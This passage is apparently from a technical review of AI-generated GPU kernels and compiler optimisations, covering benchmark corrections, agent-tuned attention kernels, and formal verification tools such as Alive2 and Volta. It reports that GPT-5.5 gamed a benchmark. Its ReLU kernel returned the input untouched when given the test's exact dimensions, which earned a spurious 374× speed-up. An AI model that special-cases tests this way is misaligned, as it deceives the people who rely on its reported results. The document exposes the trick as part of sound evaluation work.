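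They first made the comparison fairer to PyTorch by turning on TF32, a mode that shortens 32-bit numbers to 19 bits when PyTorch multiplies matrices. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, this takes one line of code and lets the Tensor Cores do the work up to eight times as fast, with little effect on a neural network's results. The original benchmark leaves TF32 off, so a kernel could look much faster than PyTorch just by using the Tensor Cores.

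Zhang and colleagues also added hidden tests. The benchmark draws its test inputs at random between 0 and 1, and the hidden tests multiply those numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 catches a trick by GPT-5.5 on the ReLU task. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it does nothing to numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's kernel, which scored a speed-up of 374×, returned the input untouched when it had exactly the dimensions used in the test and ran a proper kernel for any other size.

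Simple arithmetic would have exposed this one. The test array has about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each. Reading them and writing the results moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on a GPU that can move 4.8 TB a second. A genuine kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second to do one of the simplest operations. *SOL-ExecBench*, a newer set of 235 kernel problems for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, scores a kernel by how close it comes to the hardware's limits instead of by its speedup over other software.

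With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and the other six models did worse. The hidden tests had the larger effect on simple operations without matrix multiplication, while TF32 accounted for most of the fall on longer chains of operations, from 1.67× to 0.88×. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks.

But 0.88× may understate GPT-5.5's performance. In one task, its kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed, although it had sensibly merged four small steps into one. Zhang and colleagues explain that merging saves little when the multiplication takes most of the time, but that can't make a kernel nearly five times slower. The slowdown more likely arose because the kernel multiplied in full 32-bit precision while PyTorch used the faster, less precise TF32 format, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the benchmark in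 BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on the chains of operations and 1.12× on whole networks.

Those gains were measured against PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs each operation as a separate kernel. PyTorch can also compile a model and merge many of the operations automatically, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to widen the gap on chains and whole networks. So part of the models' gain here comes from work that a compiler already does.

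### NVIDIA's agents against its own library

Attention is the opposite kind of test, because experts have spent months tuning it for each new chip. In this step, a language model compares each token with the others to determine which ones matter. FlashAttention, an open-source kernel, computes the table of comparisons one tile at a time so that the full table never has to go into slow memory. NVIDIA has its own attention kernel in its closed library, cuDNN.

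In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human help. The agent could read hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the latest version. It tried over 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions of the kernel. The researchers work at NVIDIA, so the paper's figures are a vendor's, but its baselines are the strongest in this area.

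The final kernel was 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 on the kind of attention that language models use, where a token cannot attend to later ones. For attention in both directions, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long inputs and no faster on short ones. Chen, Ye and colleagues then tested the kernel on 80 combinations of input length, batch size and attention type, most of which the agent had not optimised for. It beat cuDNN on 68 and FlashAttention-4 on 74, with average gains of 10% and 3% respectively.

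Gains this small are hard to measure precisely. When the team used the baseline speeds published by FlashAttention-4's developers instead of measuring them again, the lead over cuDNN for language-model attention became 3.6–7.5%. The choice of baseline measurements changed the result by about as much as the gain itself.

The agent made the kind of changes that experts make. The largest single gain, 8.1% for attention in both directions, came from removing a branch, as in AlphaDev's sorting routines. The old kernel checked whether a running total needed rescaling and skipped the step if not, but the check made threads wait for one another every time. The new version always rescales, multiplying by 1 when no change is needed.

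The agent also changed how the kernel divides registers among its 16 warps, which share 2,048 registers in each block of the B200. FlashAttention-4's pattern uses all of them, giving 192 to each of eight warps, 80 to each of four and 48 to each of the last four. The profiler showed that the warps with 80 were running out and moving values to slower memory. The agent cut the 192 to 184 and raised the others to 88 and 56, which kept the total at 2,048 and improved performance by 2.1% for bidirectional attention. An expert could have found the same numbers, but would have had to try many combinations after each change to the rest of the kernel.

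The agent's lead was much larger where experts had put in less work. On a newer form of attention called GatedDeltaNet, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the open-source library's. On a form used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, it beat NVIDIA's library by about 5%. The size of a gain therefore means little unless we know how much work experts had already put into the existing kernel.

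Manuals and example code helped only modestly. In 24-hour searches on two other kernels, removing them made the results 2.4% and 12.5% slower. Removing a supervisor that noticed when the agent was stuck and suggested new directions nearly doubled the run time of one kernel. In Barber's account of Together's agents, a hub of expert knowledge slowed progress.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

Most kernels are less optimised than those for attention, and Meta built KernelEvolve to produce them in bulk. A model writes a kernel in Triton, tests and profiles it, and searches through a tree of revisions, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Meta claims speed-ups of 1.25× to 17× over PyTorch on its own workloads.

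The paper's most detailed example is a convolution over a sequence of events. PyTorch runs it as five kernels, several of which only rearrange data in memory, while the generated version needs two. An experienced PyTorch user would avoid some of the rearranging by treating the sequence as a thin image, which calls a better-tuned library routine. The table compares the generated version with both PyTorch versions in FP16.

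| Chip and input | Against plain PyTorch | Against the image version |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, the size Meta uses | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI350, the size Meta uses | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta's MTIA v3, the size Meta uses | 6.54× | 4.71× |
| NVIDIA H100, a much larger size that Meta didn't tune for | 0.63× | 0.49× |

On the AMD chip, nearly all of the lead disappears against the better baseline. On the size it wasn't tuned for, the kernel takes twice as long as the library, so Meta switches back to the library whenever the generated kernel is slower. This is a sensible precaution, since each kernel covers a narrow range of cases. Elsewhere, the paper lists a speed-up of 1.0× for a kernel that took 0.313 milliseconds, against 0.148 for PyTorch, presumably because Meta would run the PyTorch version there.

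The large gains on MTIA, Meta's own chip, are partly due to how little software exists for it. On an older version of the chip, PyTorch lacks several operations that Meta's models use to prepare data, so that work has to run on a CPU. Any reasonable kernel that stays on the chip will be much faster. Meta's engineers probably care more about having these kernels than about the size of the speedup, since a single missing operation can stop them from running a whole model on the chip.

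### Unfamiliar hardware

AI-written kernels should help most on new chips, because experts haven't had time to tune kernels for them, but a model's training data also contains the least about those chips.

The Triton compiler for Huawei's Ascend processors is still under development. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* that agents trained mostly on GPU code tend to work by trial and error on Ascend. The Huawei team therefore let its agent look inside the compiler when measurements alone didn't explain why a kernel was slow.

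One kernel had to add the two largest of 32 numbers. It found the largest, looked up its position, excluded it and searched again. The agent learned from the compiler's source that the chip finds a maximum quickly but tracks its position with slow, one-at-a-time instructions. It rewrote the kernel to add every pair of numbers and take the largest sum, which gives the same result without needing positions. For 5, 9 and 7, the sums are 14, 12 and 16, and the largest is 9 + 7. The new kernel does far more arithmetic but ran 1.42 times as fast.

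Across 37 kernels, the system's average speed-up was 4.35× over its own first attempt at each kernel. Because the baseline was not expert code, this mainly shows how poor the first attempts were.

The poor results on new instruction sets that maderix cited come from *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). According to *Contour* (2026), an agent gets a task, the chip's manual and the layout of the data in memory, and must write code in the chip's own instructions. It can search the manual and repair its code over several rounds. Agents sometimes produced correct and competitive kernels, but GPT-5.2 failed at almost all of the larger blocks.

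OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, and the rise from 0.73 to 1.00 on matrix multiplication suggests that a repeat of the test would give better results. But Meta's agents also had an easier task on MTIA, because they wrote their kernels in Triton and the company's engineers had already built a Triton compiler for the chip.

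## Proving that the faster code is correct

A chess engine builds its moves from the rules, so it can misjudge a position but can't play an illegal move. A model that writes code can produce a kernel that runs twice as fast, looks right, passes every test and still gives a wrong answer on some input. Proof would rule out such errors, but provers cover only some kinds of code. In the clearest experiment so far, a kernel was slightly faster than Triton's without a proof requirement and about four times slower with one. Extending the prover removed most such slowdowns, but made the prover harder to trust.

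### Legal by construction or checked afterwards

In MLGO and Magellan, LLVM determines which calls can legally be inlined, and the network or evolved rule only chooses among them, as a chess engine chooses among legal moves. As long as LLVM's passes are correct, nobody has to check each output.

The drawback is that an optimiser built on fixed transformations can't find anything those transformations don't express, as Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. No sequence of inlining decisions will turn a bit-counting loop into a 20-step formula. A model that writes the code itself can make that change, but then every output needs its own check.

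### A rewrite that fails on one input

Suppose a program tests whether 0 − x is greater than 0. A model notices that this is the same as testing whether x is negative, and removes the subtraction:

(0 − x) > 0 → x < 0

This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but an 8-bit signed number can only hold values from −128 to 127, and on most processors a result outside that range wraps around to the other end.

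| x | 0 − x in 8 bits | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | False | False |
| 0 | 0 | False | False |
| −5 | 5 | True | True |
| −127 | 127 | True | True |
| −128 | −128 | False | True |

The two versions disagree on one value out of 256. With 32-bit numbers, the only bad value is −2,147,483,648, and a test with 10,000 random inputs has about one chance in 430,000 of including it. A careful tester would catch it by adding the extreme values by hand or by trying all 4.3 billion inputs. Neither method works in general, because the bad input may not be an obvious extreme and a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

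### What ordinary tests let through

The usual test for a GPU kernel tries a few random inputs at one fixed size and accepts answers close to a reference. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) used extreme values, other sizes and repeated runs to retest 2,638 model-written kernels that had already passed another project's checks. They found at least one fault in 62.1% of the kernels. In 39.5%, they found a fault that would remain at any tolerance, such as giving different answers on identical runs.

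The 39.5% falls to 8.7% without one check. Many kernels failed that check by turning a NaN or an infinity into an ordinary number. A processor returns NaN ("not a number") for calculations such as 0/0, and engineers rely on it to notice that training has gone wrong. A user whose data never contains a NaN may not care, but each kernel was meant to replace a PyTorch operation exactly. The corpus had no separate record of correctness, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speed-up.

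Stricter tests aren't automatically better. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing validators with its own audit, which also checks for forbidden library calls and misleading timings. Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the audit, excluding those on which it reached no verdict. These rates aren't estimates of how often models go wrong, because the 716 kernels included some built to be bad. The validators also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

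Li and colleagues used the audit to choose kernels and found an acceptable one for only 62 of 232 tasks. Of those 62 kernels, one was unsafe and one was unreviewed. The existing validators accepted kernels for between 40% and 91% of the tasks, but 15–41% of those kernels were unsafe. Some of the gap is avoidable. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, caught every planted bug in a set of 24 operations, without rejecting a correct kernel, by testing awkward sizes and setting the tolerance separately for each operation and number format.

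### Alive2

Alive2 checks a rewrite in LLVM's IR without running it. It translates the old and new code into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which the new code is wrong. In the example above, the solver would find −2,147,483,648. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rewrite is correct for every input of that size.

"Wrong" doesn't simply mean "different". C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so Clang marks the subtraction with a flag, nsw, which promises that it won't overflow. If it does overflow, LLVM calls the result poison. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the rule that Alive2 applies, called refinement. For every input:

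- If the old code does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns poison, the new code may return any value, but it must not do anything immediately undefined.
- Otherwise, the new code must return the same value.

Removing the subtraction is legal with the flag because the old code returns poison for the one bad input. Without the flag, as in a language whose integers wrap around, the same change is a bug. Xu and colleagues say that manual tests can't reliably catch such mistakes, so LLVM's developers rely on Alive2.

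Alive2 has three main limits. The solver can run out of time on long or complicated code. It checks one size of number at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. It also handles a loop by copying the body a fixed number of times, so with eight copies it can miss a bug that first appears on the ninth pass.

### Models that write the proof

Proof assistants such as Lean don't have these limits, but someone has to write the proof, which can take far more work than the code. Models can now do much of that work. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which an ordinary program splits the problem into cases, proves the routine ones, and leaves gaps for a language model to fill. Lean's small core program checks the finished proof, so a mistake by the model can't get a false proof accepted. Another copy of the process looks for a counterexample at the same time.

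Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 had timed out on ten of the valid ones. Trivet also proved rewrites for all bit widths at once, and some rewrites with loops, but only loops of a restricted form.

Ye and colleagues went further by asking agents to invent the optimisation as well as prove it correct. An agent receives a function written in Lean and must return a faster one, with a proof that the two agree on every input. The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. It also doesn't matter if the agent sees the test inputs, because storing their answers wouldn't help with the proof.

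The agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote faster versions of 156 of the 189 functions and proved them correct. One original function found the longest increasing subsequence in a list by trying both taking and skipping each number, which can create 2ⁿ branches for n numbers. The agent replaced this search with a table that takes about n² steps to fill, and proved that each table entry matches the old search. The new version ran over 4,000 times faster. But the median speed-up over all 189 functions was only 1.12×.

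Few real programs are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs first. The proved rewrites made 17 of these programs 1.12 times as fast on average. But the optimised Lean versions ran at only about 0.15 times the speed of the originals, so this approach does not yet beat GCC. The proofs are sound, but they cover only the rewrites from one Lean program to another. The translation into Lean was only tested, and across 40 programs the Lean versions passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed.

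One idea from this work also applies to facts that only the programmer knows, such as Kreinin's limit of 20,000. If a fast version g is correct whenever a condition P holds, the program can use

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and the original f(x) if not.

The agent then has to prove only that g matches f whenever P holds. In Kreinin's loop, P could be that the largest b times the largest c is at most 20,000, which the program can check in one quick pass over the 8-bit numbers. If later data exceeds the limit, the program stays correct but runs more slowly. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) also splits the checking between the compiler and the running program, because symbolic verification alone covers too little model-written code.

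### Volta

GPU kernels need a different kind of checker because hundreds of threads run at once. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which runs a kernel with symbols instead of numbers. Volta runs each thread until the thread has to wait for others, and records the memory locations it reads and writes. If two threads use the same location without synchronising and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if there is no race, every possible order of the threads gives the same result, so checking one order is enough.

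Volta ends up with a formula for each output, and compares the old kernel's formulas with the new one's. Softmax, a step in attention, turns scores into proportions. For two scores, the plain version calculates

y₁ = e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂).

FlashAttention first subtracts the larger score, M, from both:

y₁ = e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the two agree for all scores. Volta proved this kind of equivalence for full attention kernels, and took less than three minutes on every kernel tested. It also proved that a model-written convolution was correct after 13 rounds of optimisation, and that three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code were correct.

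It also found faults that tests miss. Three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial have races, because they rely on a form of synchronisation that NVIDIA later withdrew. In the model-written convolution, 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. The extra 16 threads read zeros and never used them, so nothing crashed, and NVIDIA's memory checker didn't report the error. The same code might fail on future hardware.

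Volta treats every number as exact, but real kernels round. With scores of 100 and 0, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit number, so the plain softmax divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while FlashAttention's version correctly returns 1. Volta still proves the two equivalent. Here the faster kernel is also the better one, but Volta would accept the opposite replacement too, so a kernel it has proved equivalent still needs numerical tests.

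Volta also requires array sizes in advance, and it rejects kernels that branch on their data, such as those that pick the largest few values. It checks one block of threads, on the assumption that the others behave the same way.

### What proof cost the Triton AI Compiler

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of requiring a proof by rerunning the search for five FP16 kernels on the B200. This time they accepted a kernel only if it passed the numerical tests and Volta proved it equivalent to the Triton version. When Volta didn't support something in the code, the model had to write it another way.

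| Kernel | Speed with tests only | Speed with proof as well |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |

Speeds are relative to Triton's. The first two kernels lost no speed, but the other three depend on the B200's Tensor Core instructions, which the original Volta didn't model. The model had to avoid those instructions, which made these three kernels slower than the compiler's. So the loss came mainly from gaps in what Volta models, and it should shrink as people fill them.

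Costa and colleagues filled some of the gaps by adding support for the newer Tensor Core instructions, registers that hold several small numbers, and asynchronous copies, which continue while the threads do other work. The extended Volta treats such a copy as unfinished until the right synchronisation instruction, and reports an error if anything else accesses the same memory before then. It verified kernels written without any restriction in 16 of 22 cases, including ten of the 12 common kernels. FlashAttention was among those ten, so it kept its full speed-up.

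BitDelta, which had the largest speed-up, wasn't proved correct. It sets the sign bits of numbers directly, but Volta treats numbers as exact quantities and doesn't represent their bits. Volta also can't handle atomic operations, in which threads deliberately update the same memory location, or branches that depend on the data.

The extension enlarged the trusted code base, the code in which a bug could let a wrong kernel through, from 42,000 lines to 60,000. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their additions are sound, and they haven't yet written the formal description that a proof of soundness would need. A "verified" result from the extended Volta is therefore weaker evidence than one from the original, though still much better than random tests alone. Someone will also have to model the new instructions in each generation of GPU, which is the work that replacing the compiler with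 learned models was meant to avoid.

### Verifiers in training and search

Researchers can also use a verifier to train a model. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a small open model, Qwen-3B, to do the work of InstCombine, LLVM's peephole pass, and used Alive2 to score its attempts. Before training, 73.2% of its outputs were provably correct, but most of those were copies of the input. Only 16.4% of all outputs were both correct and different from the input.

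The last stage of training therefore rewarded speed as well as correctness. If Alive2 proved the new code correct and it was u times as fast as the unoptimised code, the reward was

((u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ, up to a maximum of 1,

where U is a target speed-up and γ is greater than 1. With U = 3 and γ = 2, a speed-up of 2× earns 0.25 and one of 3× earns 1. Wrong code and unchanged code both earn 0, whereas SuperCoder's reward gave about 1 for returning gcc's code untouched.

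After training, 89.9% of the outputs were provably correct, and only 1.5% were copies. By LLVM's estimates of instruction times, the model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. The model beat InstCombine on 20% of functions and lost on 23%. Keeping the better version of each function gave a 17% gain over InstCombine alone, which suggests that a model like this is most useful alongside InstCombine. Fang and colleagues left out functions on which Alive2 couldn't verify InstCombine's output, so 89.9% probably overstates how the model would do on ordinary code.

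*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) uses Alive2 only after training. Its model decides when a program should put off calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. Alive2 checks whether each rewrite is correct, but not whether it is worth making. If a rewrite fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. No wrong rewrite got through, but on about three-quarters of the benchmarks the programs ran slower than they did with Wyvern, the hand-written optimiser that the model had learned from. The model used the optimisation less often than Wyvern did.

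### Hand-written compilers have bugs too

Defenders of learned compilers can fairly reply that ordinary compilers don't meet this standard either. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr spent three years giving random C programs to compilers and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Lebar's agents showed that the problem persists, and Fang and colleagues found it "quite common" for InstCombine to produce code that Alive2 can prove wrong.

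This is a good reason not to assume that LLVM's output is correct, but it doesn't make model-written code equally trustworthy. Millions of programs are compiled with the same LLVM rules, so users have a good chance of running into a bad one, and a single fix then corrects it for everyone. A generated kernel may have only one user, and a fault in it can stay hidden until an input triggers it. A fair comparison would run both kinds of code through the same prover and count the failures, but Fang and colleagues' data can't be used for this because of how they filtered it.

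The reply also doesn't apply to every compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs that its optimisation passes preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code. They found some bugs early on in parts the proofs didn't cover, but by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

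CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles, whereas Alive2 and Volta must check each new piece of code separately. But CompCert can use only optimisations that people have proved correct, and it has far fewer than GCC or LLVM. Extending it has been slow because experts took a long time to write the proofs. That may be changing, since Ye and colleagues report that agents have built a verified compiler in Lean.
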